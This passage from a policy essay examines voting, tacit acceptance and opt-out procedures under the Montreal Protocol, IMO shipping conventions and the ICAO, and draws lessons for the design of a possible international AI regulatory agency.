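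These tests protect different states. Suppose 60 parties vote on a cut, and the only two to vote no are large industrial countries that together consume 55 percent of the chemicals. Under the 1987 text the cut fails, because its 58 supporters account for only 45 percent of consumption. Under the present text it passes and binds both countries, because they make up far less than half of the developed group.

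The old voting rule favoured rich countries because they used most of the chemicals. China and India were still outside the treaty when the parties met in London, and developing countries wanted both money and an equal say before they accepted limits. The parties agreed to the new voting rule and a fund for developing countries in the same package. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An AI agency that copied the present rule would give the United States and China little protection, because the two could vote together and still lose. A copy of the 1987 rule that counted computing power instead of chemicals would protect them much better, but it would also let them block rules that everybody else wanted.

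The 1987 text had another voting rule, which later versions dropped. Under that rule, a 50 percent cut in CFCs scheduled for July 1998 would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A negotiating draft published by the Ozone Secretariat had set the consumption threshold at only half of the global total, so before signing, the negotiators made the cut harder to cancel. Large consumers could therefore block a stricter schedule, but they needed a great deal of support to stop the one they had already accepted.

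### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. The table gives their main effects, with dates for developed countries unless noted. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. Halons are fire-fighting chemicals.

| Meeting | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs and halons by 2000, instead of a 50% cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons |
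| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994; earlier end dates for two industrial solvents |
| Vienna, 1995 | End of methyl bromide by 2010; tighter cap on HCFCs; end of HCFCs in developing countries by 2040 |
| Montreal, 1997 | End of methyl bromide by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on the CFCs that developed countries could still make for developing ones, falling to zero in 2010 |
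| Montreal, 2007 | Faster HCFC cuts everywhere; end of HCFCs in developing countries by 2030, apart from a small allowance for repairs |
| Quito, 2018 | Small HCFC allowances for existing fire equipment, rocket engines and burn treatments |

The 2018 round loosened the rules slightly, so adjustments can relax controls as well as tighten them. A state that fears being outvoted on a cut can hope for relief through a later adjustment.

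CFCs are the clearest example of what adjustments can do. This table shows how much a hypothetical developed country that consumed 10,000 tonnes in 1986 could consume in later years under each version of the schedule, ignoring exemptions.

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1996 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 8,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
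| 1999 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 2000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Over the six years from 1995 to 2000, the country could have consumed about 40,500 tonnes under the 1987 text. The London adjustments reduced that to 14,500 tonnes, and the Copenhagen adjustments to 2,500. A government that ratified in 1988 had agreed to halve its use of CFCs within about ten years. By the end of 1992, it had to stop using them almost entirely within just over three years, although its parliament had approved no new treaty text on CFCs.

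The parties could hardly have ratified the Copenhagen adjustments before the required cuts began. The adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, about three months before the 75 percent cut began on 1 January 1994. The parties adopted the London Amendment at the same meeting as the first adjustments, but it entered into force seventeen months after them and at first bound only the states that had ratified it.

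### The parties have never voted

None of these seven rounds went to a vote, and Helfer found the same for the earlier ones. In fact, the parties have apparently never voted on anything. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) reports that Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, hoped in July 2026 that a dispute over committee seats would not end in a vote, "which would be a first under the Montreal Protocol".

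A small dispute over a committee seat shows how strongly the parties avoid voting. Eastern European states couldn't agree on a candidate for the committee that examines breaches of the treaty, so in November 2025 Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) reports that 24 states supported Czechia and only Kyrgyzstan backed Russia. The parties argued past midnight, then postponed the decision for eight months. In July 2026 the regional group settled on Azerbaijan, and the parties approved it by acclamation at a meeting that lasted about an hour.

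The unused vote may still have shaped the adjustments. A government that expects to be outvoted has more reason to compromise than one that can block a change, so it does better to bargain for a later date or an exemption and then join the consensus. The record can't show how much this mattered, because governments also had other reasons to agree. But it does show that no party has ever had to obey an adjustment it voted against, which makes the Protocol a weaker precedent for binding an outvoted great power than article 2(9) suggests.

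### A new chemical needs ratification

The parties can use adjustments only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear. It required the parties to follow the ordinary amendment procedure but also provided that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of those voting accepted it. The London Amendment deleted the sentence on the two-thirds vote.

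This also limits the meaning of "binding on all parties". The Copenhagen meeting brought methyl bromide into the treaty by an amendment that 24 parties had still not accepted in November 2004. The faster schedule of 1997 therefore presumably did not bind them.

The regulation of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) shows how much slower this route is. Industry adopted HFCs to replace HCFCs because they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed adding them to the treaty in 2009, and the parties agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in January 2019 and requires countries to cut their use of HFCs in steps, with the last group finishing in 2047.

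Ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. For Azerbaijan, which ratified late, the amendment took effect only in 2026, years after the first cuts for its group, and its delegates asked the other parties to clarify how the schedule should apply.

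The amendment is working despite the gaps. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. Future cuts may be faster because the parties can now adjust the HFC schedule, although each state had to decide for itself whether to enter that system.

Nitrous oxide could be the next addition. It comes largely from farming, and Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance that the treaty doesn't control. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only asking the expert panels for information on it, not setting a limit. Bahrain, with support from Saudi Arabia and several other countries, objected that developing countries depend on agriculture and already have enough to do. Russia denied that the gas had any connection with ozone. Switzerland, the European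 Union, Britain and South Africa welcomed further discussion, but Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that it could consult other African governments.

If the parties had been able to add chemicals by a binding vote, Bahrain and Russia would have had much more to fear from an expert report. Governments were probably more willing to accept the power because it is narrow. A state that joins knows which chemicals the others can make it give up, though it doesn't know when.

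### Exemptions and the American courts

Farmers use methyl bromide to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and many American growers had no substitute they liked. The United States still joined the 1997 consensus to end its use by 2005, partly because the adjustment allowed exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also contains the later texts, shows that the exemption for critical farm uses dates from 1995 and that the 1997 version was no longer limited to agriculture. A separate clause excludes fumigation for quarantine and before shipping from the controls entirely.

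A critical-use exemption gives a state some of what an objection would, but the state has to justify its request, experts review it, the other parties must agree, and the exemption covers a limited period. The first American request was so large that the parties held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle it. They allowed the United States 35 percent of its 1991 consumption for 2005, with no more than 30 percentage points coming from new production and imports. American exemptions then shrank and ended after 2016. Norway's objection to the whaling ban, by contrast, does not need to be renewed and is still in force.

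That first exemption led to a court case about the legal force of the parties' decisions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to put the exemption into effect, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The parties had told governments to allow new production only where existing stocks could not meet the need, and NRDC argued that the EPA's rule allowed too much.

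The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the EPA in *NRDC v. EPA* in August 2006. It held that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If they were, the court reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or let the parties amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional problems. The court therefore read the treaty as creating a continuing political commitment, which other governments could press the United States to honour.

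The case concerned decisions about an exemption. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis because the Senate consented to a treaty whose text says that they bind all parties. The Clean Air Act, which carries out the treaty in American law, also defines the Protocol to include adjustments and requires the EPA to speed up its schedules when the Protocol's become faster. American companies are therefore bound by an EPA rule that Congress required in advance.

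Some doubt remains, because the court's worry about foreign lawmaking could apply to adjustments too. A company might argue that Congress can't tell an agency to follow whatever schedule other governments adopt. That argument would be strongest if the United States had voted against the adjustment, but American delegations went along with all seven rounds, so no court has had to rule on it. Even if the company won, the United States would still owe the cut to the other parties under international law, but it could not effectively make the company comply until Congress acted.

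A binding vote in an AI agency could face the same difficulty. Unless Congress had passed provisions like those in the Clean Air Act, an adjusted compute threshold might bind the American government but not American companies.

### Why has nobody left?

Leaving the Protocol is legally easy. Under article 19, a party may give notice of withdrawal at any time from four years after it took on the first CFC limits, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Even governments hostile to environmental treaties have stayed. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, but in November 2025 it and Norway proposed ways to make the Protocol's meetings cheaper and more efficient.

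Trade restrictions give parties a reason to stay in the Protocol. The 1987 text required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and the London Amendment banned exports to non-parties starting in 1993. Parties must also discourage exports to them of technology for making and using the chemicals. These restrictions don't apply to a non-party if a meeting of the parties confirms that it follows the rules anyway.

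These bans became stronger as the treaty grew. In 1989 a country outside it could still trade with many others. Now every potential trading partner is a party, so a country that left to keep using a controlled chemical would have to make all of it at home. A small importer that left would lose the supply it was trying to keep. A large producer could still supply its home market and would lose mainly its exports. Trade limits on AI chips could have the same weakness against a country that makes its own.

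The London Amendment extended the penalty to parties that accept only some of the controls. For trade purposes, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it hasn't accepted. A government that refuses an amendment can therefore lose access to the chemicals that amendment controls while remaining a party for all the others.

It is hard to tell how much trade bans speed up ratification. The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with states outside it doesn't begin until 2033, yet states seem to be joining at least as fast as they joined the 1992 amendment. Kigali has been ratified by 89 percent of the parties after ten years, while the 1992 amendment had reached 87 percent after twelve. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that Kigali lags behind the older amendments, which have 197 ratifications each, but those have been open for far longer. Some states may be ratifying Kigali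 early because they know the ban is coming.

The parties can also restrict trade with a member that breaks the rules. North Korea repeatedly produced and consumed more HCFCs than it had promised, and in November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had taken such a step. North Korea has not left the protocol, but it is an unusual country and a year is a short time, so this is weak evidence of how a large economy would react.

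For developing countries, money is a more direct reason to stay. The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a new chemical. A country that left would lose that support. The original text also gave a ten-year delay to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. These countries could keep using CFCs until 2010, fourteen years after developed countries had to stop.

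The London Amendment links developing countries' duty to comply to the funding and technology they receive. A developing country may notify the Secretariat that it can't meet its obligations because either has fallen short. The parties then discuss the case at their next meeting, and until then they can't start the procedure for breaches against that country. This gives a government in difficulty an alternative to leaving or cheating, but it is much weaker than an opt-out because the other parties decide what happens next.

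The fund came under strain when the parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. Expert advisers had estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, about half of it also left over, so new contributions have fallen by roughly a quarter.

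The Ozone Secretariat calls the new package adequate. Donors had argued for months that the estimates were inflated and cited the unspent money as proof, which is a fair point. But developing countries now have to finish phasing out HCFCs while they start cutting HFCs. If some of them miss their targets or hold back from further commitments, that will indicate how much their cooperation depends on payment.

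Rich countries pay for the fund, so it can't explain why they stay. American officials expected the benefits of preventing skin cancers to far exceed the cost of replacing CFCs. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to make the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and a faster phase-out enlarged the market for its substitutes. A government whose leading companies stand to profit from a stricter rule is unlikely to oppose it and be outvoted.

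Differences between chemicals support this explanation. Good substitutes arrived early for most uses of CFCs, and the parties tightened the CFC schedule twice in under three years. Governments kept exceptions where good substitutes did not arrive early. Methyl bromide has stopped declining in the atmosphere because quarantine and shipping uses continue. Aircraft still rely on a halon whose production developed countries had to end in 1994. The industry uses recycled halon, which the treaty doesn't count as production. Aircraft designs now being built will need the halon for at least another 50 years, but the experts expect supplies to run out around 2035.

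AI companies are in a different position, because a limit on training the most capable models would restrict the product they most want to sell, and no safer substitute would earn them as much. A rule on testing or security is closer to the Montreal case, since a leading company may already meet the standard and gain when its competitors have to catch up.

The simplest explanation for why parties have stayed in the Protocol is that they have never outvoted anybody. A government usually has most reason to leave just after it loses on something important, and under the Protocol that hasn't happened. Trade bans and funding may well have kept some states from leaving, but they haven't been tested on a powerful state that had just lost a vote.

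The need for consensus has limited the parties' recent work on HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make a common HCFC. Atmospheric measurements imply much larger emissions than governments report. In November 2025 one delegation wanted more detail from the experts on the gap in eastern China since about 2015, but the parties removed the reference after others objected. A year later, in Kigali, they encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on better licensing systems to stop illegal trade, though some of the tools discussed would have been voluntary.

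## Shipping rules that bind unless states object in time

The Montreal parties have never voted on a rule, but members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, vote when they disagree. Most of the resulting rules take effect by tacit acceptance, which means they bind every party that doesn't refuse them in time. Refusing achieves little, because inspectors can still hold a country's ships to the rule when they call at foreign ports. When the United States strongly opposed a rule on ship emissions in 2025, it threatened the governments that planned to vote yes rather than objecting or leaving.

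### Amendments that never took effect

In the 1960s, an amendment to a shipping treaty usually took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* notes that an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the treaty had needed to enter into force. Members amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments got enough acceptances. In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included all the amendments.

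Pollution rules had the same problem. Members agreed on a change to the 1954 oil pollution convention in October 1971, and i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists it as not in force. Even governments that favour an amendment are often slow to ratify it, so opposition was probably not the main cause of these delays.

Amendments to the IMO's founding treaty still follow the old procedure. In 1991 the members agreed to write an existing IMO committee into the treaty, but the change did not enter into force until December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*.

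From 1972 the IMO's new treaties used tacit acceptance for their technical rules. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

### How the parties change a MARPOL annex

MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, has separate annexes for oil, sewage, garbage, air pollution and other hazards. acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), a South African law, reproduces the treaty's article 16, which sets out how to amend them:

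1. A party proposes a change, and the IMO sends it to all members and parties at least six months before the Marine Environment Protection Committee considers it.
2. The parties to the annex vote in the committee. The change needs two-thirds of the votes cast.
3. The committee sets a date at least ten months away, on which silence will count as acceptance. A third of the parties can block the change by objecting before then. So can any group of parties whose merchant fleets make up half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size.
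4. If neither group blocks it, the change takes effect six months after that date.

Suppose an annex has 105 parties, and they vote 60 to 30 for a change, with 15 abstaining. The change passes with exactly two-thirds of the votes cast. Blocking it afterwards takes 35 objections, so the 30 opponents would have to win over five other governments. They have at least ten months to do so.

A few states with large fleets can also block a change. Shipowners often register their ships in countries with which they have little other connection, so Liberia and Panama have enormous fleets on paper and the United States has a small one. The tonnage test therefore gives the United States, the world's largest economy, very little formal power. An AI agency that used a similar test based on computing power would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the United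 States or the country where it is located.

The original Montreal text also used a 50 percent test, but it required the supporters of a cut to account for half of consumption. Under MARPOL the opponents have to assemble half of the tonnage, so a government with a large fleet helps a rule take effect by not objecting.

Usually no state tries to block an amendment. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* describes a typical case, a change to the garbage rules that took effect in August 2005 without a blocking objection.

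Article 16 also keeps the older procedure, now called explicit acceptance, as an option. The committee can choose it when it adopts a change to an annex. The choice makes a large difference:

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of a party's silence | Counts as acceptance | Counts for nothing |
| Test for taking effect | No block by a third of the parties or half of world tonnage | Acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage |
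| Earliest start | 16 months after adoption | Six months after enough parties have accepted |
| Parties bound | All except those that opt out | Only those that accept |

### Why a lone objector gains little

A single party can also opt out of a change that everyone else accepts. It can declare, without giving a reason, that it doesn't accept the change or that the change will need its express approval. It can do this until the day the change takes effect, which is six months after the deadline for a collective block. As written, this opt-out is about as generous as the one in the whaling convention.

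Under article 16 of MARPOL, a state that objects to an amendment is treated as a non-party for that amendment, but article 5 requires parties to apply the rules to non-parties' ships as far as necessary to avoid giving them more favourable treatment. If a state objects to a limit on sulphur in fuel, owners of ships on its register can still expect Dutch inspectors to check the fuel when those ships call at Rotterdam. The objection helps only ships that stay in the state's own waters or trade with other objectors.

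Under the 1974 SOLAS convention, port inspectors who have clear grounds to believe that a ship's condition doesn't match its safety certificate must keep it in port until it can sail safely. The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, and on the high seas only the state where the ship is registered can normally punish an offence. Without port inspections, a state would therefore gain much more by objecting to a rule.

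Norway's whalers hunt in coastal waters and can sell the meat at home, so foreign inspectors have little power over them. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a port is probably a foreign market. Governments could refuse to admit models that hadn't passed the required tests, even if the developer's own government had objected to them. That would put pressure on a company that wanted to sell abroad, but would do little to stop one training a dangerous model for its own government.

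### The Net-Zero Framework

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of cutting shipping's emissions to net zero by around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their main plan for reaching it. It would limit the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, with two levels of target that tighten over time. The owner of a ship that missed its targets would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries cut their shipping emissions.

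The framework would form a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution. The annex has more than 100 parties, whose fleets make up 97 percent of world tonnage, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, a guide by the law firm Thommessen.

IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025) records that the committee approved the measures at that session. Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025) reports that the United States withdrew its delegation midway through the talks and that Saudi Arabia then called for a vote. The vote was 63 in favour and 16 against, with 24 abstentions.

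This vote only sent the text forward for adoption. The *MEPC 83 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, notes that the vote was not a formal decision under article 16. The binding vote was due in October.

The same result in October would have adopted the framework, with 80 percent of the votes cast in favor. But the framework would have fallen short of two-thirds if just 11 supporters had switched to no, or if 16 of the 24 abstainers had voted no.

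### The United States presses the other voters

In August 2025 four members of the American cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, attacked the framework in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They called it a global carbon tax levied by "an unaccountable UN organization" and said it would raise the price of energy, transport and cruises, with even small vessels facing millions of dollars in fees. They also argued that it would benefit China by requiring expensive fuels that were not available on a global scale, while shutting out liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American industry leads. They warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed.

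A State Department spokesperson soon told Reuters that the department was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies (*U.S. Threatens Nations with Tariffs Over Support for IMO Net-Zero Shipping Deal*, 2025). The Dutch government confirmed that American representatives had warned it of tariffs or other measures if it supported adoption.

In October, days before the meeting, American cabinet members added that supporters' ships might be barred from American ports and that officials who sponsored such policies might face sanctions. *NZF opposition*, a profile in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called government officials and ship registries directly, mostly in smaller countries that depended economically on the United States.

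Registry states were a sensible target because they had votes in October and, if the framework passed anyway, could use their tonnage to help block it during the following ten months.

### The October meeting votes to stop

The committee met from 14 to 17 October 2025. On the second day, the United States asked it to use explicit acceptance for the framework. *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, in Lloyd's List, reports that American delegates called the change a simple way to forestall their concerns about the framework's costs to trade. They accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal".

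The change to explicit acceptance could have kept the framework from taking effect even if the members adopted it. With more than 100 parties to Annex VI, at least 67 would have had to accept it in writing, more than the 63 that had voted yes in April. The draft also set fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring due to start in January 2028. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), written for an association of shipowners, warned that some requirements might have become retroactive if acceptance had taken longer than planned.

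Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil's delegate said explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and India's delegate called the existing system crucial. China had backed the framework on the first day but seemed to favour explicit acceptance on the second. The drafting group left both options in the text, and the committee never voted on them.

On the last day, Saudi Arabia called for a vote to adjourn the meeting for a year, an idea Singapore had first proposed. The motion passed by 57 to 49, according to Bureau Veritas' *MEPC ES.2 & ISWG GHG 20 Joint Summary Report*. The IMO's announcement, IMO (2025), reports the adjournment but not the vote count. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) says the IMO won't release a record of the discussions until the session resumes and finishes.

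The motion passed with 54 percent of the votes. If the same 106 parties had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, and only 49 parties had opposed the delay. The framework would probably have failed, although some of the governments that preferred to wait might have voted yes if forced to choose. Adjournment spared those governments from publicly defying either the United States or the framework's supporters.

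The delay also held up three amendments unrelated to carbon pricing, because members had bundled them into the same text. One would create a zone with stricter limits on ship exhaust in the north-east Atlantic.

### A new text instead of a vote in 2026

In 2026 the United States tried to end the framework. Its submission, described in ENGINE's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework*, argued that the October meeting had shown "severe divergence" among members. The United States also backed an alternative from Saudi Arabia, Russia and six other countries, and wanted any replacement to require explicit acceptance. Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission* quotes its reason, which was that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue".

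Liberia and Panama now opposed the fund, according to S&P Global, and joined Argentina in proposing a fuel standard that would raise no revenue. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported in September that the framework had nonetheless come through another round of negotiations largely intact.

The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that a working group failed to agree on a text in the last week of November, although researchers at University College London found that most states that spoke still supported the April 2025 design. Several delegations now argued that Annex VI couldn't contain any compulsory payments. On 30 November the IMO gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to the committee's regular meeting, according to Ship &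 Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

That meeting ended on 4 December without a vote on the framework. Members instead agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that under the outline the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from January 2030.

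The outline is weaker than the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it replaces the framework's two levels of target with a single one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. They could earn a return on those investments, and so might profit from missing a target.

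Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote. He thought a divisive vote would make it harder for members to do the remaining work of writing guidelines and setting up systems for checking and certifying fuels. His concern is reasonable, because the framework could fail after adoption if major shipping countries refused to help run it. But Tonga feared that the outline only postponed the main arguments, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said his country was willing to pursue the matter elsewhere, such as at the International Court of Justice.

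### Was tacit acceptance the wrong procedure?

The American complaint about procedure has some force. Tacit acceptance was designed to keep technical rules up to date, but the framework would have raised tens of billions of dollars for a new fund. BIMCO, which wanted to keep tacit acceptance, agreed that the framework was more than a small adjustment to MARPOL. Lloyd's List, which supported the framework, conceded that members had rushed it through in April and left important details blank. Saudi Arabia said negotiators had set the emission targets haphazardly in 48 hours, and African governments worried that the money would flow from their continent to shipowners and technology firms in richer countries.

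Supporters replied that the IMO had used tacit acceptance for more than fifty years and that nobody had questioned its use for the framework until the October meeting. The organisation's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include the payments if its parties agreed. The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that explicit acceptance could bring years or even decades of uncertainty and discourage investment in cleaner ships.

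The supporters have the better legal argument, because article 16 lets the committee use tacit acceptance for any change to an annex. But their case would have been stronger if they had settled how the fund would work before asking governments to accept it by silence. An AI agency could face the same dispute if it used a procedure meant for updating test methods to impose a large fee on developers.

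### Why the United States didn't just object

As a party to Annex VI, the United States could have let the framework pass and then opted out, but the framework would still have covered the foreign ships that carry most American overseas trade. Their owners would have passed on the cost to American customers. Opting out also would not have protected the market for American gas as a ship fuel, because that market depended on what other countries' ships could burn. Leaving MARPOL would have had the same drawbacks.

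Norway, by contrast, got nearly everything it wanted by objecting to the whaling ban, so it had no need to stop other countries from accepting it. The American case suggests that an opt-out prevents conflict over a rule only when it removes the harm the objecting state cares about. Otherwise, a powerful state has good reason to defeat the rule before anyone adopts it.

Whether an objection would satisfy a state could depend on the AI rule. An objection to a compute threshold would free American companies to train large models at home, so the United States might go no further. An objection to a testing rule would help less if other countries refused to admit untested American models, and the United States might then threaten their governments as it did over shipping.

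It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Lloyd's List wrote that the United States and Saudi Arabia were sometimes "pushing at an open door", because shipowners and some governments already had doubts. Greece and Cyprus abstained on the adjournment, in breach of European Union rules, after lobbying by shipowners who had invested heavily in gas. Still, 63 states had voted for the framework in April, and six months later only 49 voted against delaying it.

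Removing the right to opt out would not have protected the framework from this kind of pressure. If adoption had bound every party automatically, as a Montreal adjustment does, the United States would have had at least as much reason to threaten governments before the vote. The six months' notice that lets governments study a proposal would also have given American officials time to pressure them.

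## Aviation and health rules that a state may decline

The United States fought the shipping framework partly because opting out would have achieved so little. The opt-outs in civil aviation and public health are easier to use. Nearly every government has declined part of an aviation standard at some point, and few people outside the industry notice. In health, the United States rejected a set of new rules in July 2025 and declared six months later that it had left the World Health Organization (WHO). It had given notice of withdrawal almost six months before it rejected the rules, so its departure is weak evidence that the opt-out failed to keep a powerful state in.

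### Who sets aviation standards

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO's standards, set out in annexes to the treaty, cover matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. Article 90 lets a Council of 36 elected states adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, so 24 states can adopt one for all 193 (PacLII, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944).

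The Council then sends the standard to every member. It takes effect after three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of all members register their disapproval first. To stop a standard, 97 governments would have to object, whereas a third of the parties can block a shipping rule. No majority seems ever to have disapproved an aviation standard.

The Council can change an annex in months, but amending the treaty takes much longer. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists an amendment, adopted in 1990, to enlarge the Council from 33 to 36 seats. The amendment was still not in force at the start of 2000.

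Article 50 protects large aviation states to some extent by requiring the members to give states of chief importance in air transport adequate representation on the Council. But a Council seat carries one vote in 36 and no veto, so a powerful state that loses a vote relies mainly on article 38 for protection. This matters for AI because several proposals for an AI agency take ICAO as their model.

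### Notifying a difference

Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, must immediately tell ICAO how its own practice differs. This is called notifying a difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that doesn't change its own rules to match has 60 days to report this or explain what it plans to do. ICAO then informs all the other members.

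Nobody has to approve a difference, and it doesn't expire. A state can decline one clause of a standard and apply the rest, even if it voted for the standard. It can also notify a difference years later, when its own law changes. An objection under the whaling convention is less flexible, since a state must make it before a deadline. However, article 38 requires a state to report its differences, so a state that ignores a standard without reporting it breaks the treaty.

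In 2020, for example, the Council changed the annex on aircraft operation to require that regulators specifically approve the use of electronic flight bags in general aviation (roughly, flying other than by airlines). Electronic flight bags are tablets and similar devices that replace a pilot's paper charts and manuals. The requirement did not match European Union law. According to a legal text published by EU Monitor, article 38 therefore required the EU's member states to notify a difference.

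According to the Council of the EU, EU governments agree on a common position about which differences to notify, so one decision can produce 27 notices.

ICAO reports that 188 states had notified differences by 2024, which is about 97 percent of its membership. This figure doesn't measure how often or how seriously states depart from the standards. ICAO sorts differences into three grades: A if the national rule is stricter than the standard, B if it is different in character or reaches the same result by other means, and C if it is less protective or the state hasn't fully applied the standard.

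Hungary's list, published by its air traffic control company, HungaroControl (2023), uses the same grades. Its first entry, graded B, is a difference from the standard on how a state validates foreign pilot licences.

Many differences arise more from practical problems than from political opposition. For the annex on border formalities at airports, ICAO explains that states fall short because of costs, limited resources and difficulty understanding the text. Governments also interpret the same standard differently. An AI agency with a similar procedure would probably receive many notices from countries that did not object to a testing rule but lacked the staff to apply it.

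### What a difference costs

A government must publish any significant differences between its rules and ICAO's in its official handbook for pilots and airlines. ICAO holds aircraft operators responsible for knowing about them.

The more serious consequence is that other states may stop recognising the state's certificates and licences. Under article 33, every member must accept the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences that other members issue, but only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training firm, notes that a C-grade difference can release other states from this duty. Under articles 39 and 40, an aircraft or pilot that falls short of the relevant standard must also have the shortfall recorded on the certificate or licence, and then needs permission to enter each foreign country.

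If a state lets its airlines fly without a collision-warning system that the standards require, its domestic flights can continue, but any neighbour may turn its aircraft away. If the state instead requires a better system than ICAO does, its neighbours must still accept its certificates. The consequences of a difference from the standards therefore depend on whether it makes flying less safe, and on how much the state's airlines fly abroad.

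ICAO also audits how well governments oversee safety, and these audits have been compulsory since 1999. Auditors may ask about a significant difference, and they can also uncover departures from the standards that a government never reported.

Some governments check for themselves whether other countries meet ICAO standards. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight did not meet them, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until September 2023. This did not happen because Mexico had notified a difference, but it shows how falling below a standard can hurt a country whose airlines depend on a foreign market.

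The power to refuse aircraft is most useful to countries with large markets. The United States could restrict Mexican airlines and tolerate the consequences, but few countries could do the same to American airlines. An AI agency that relied on its members to refuse untested models would have the same weakness, because a small country might find it very hard to turn away the best American or Chinese systems.

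### No differences over the high seas

Under article 12, the rules of the air over the high seas are those made under the convention, such as the rule on which way two aircraft must turn when they approach each other head-on. A state can notify a difference for flights over its own territory, but not over the high seas.

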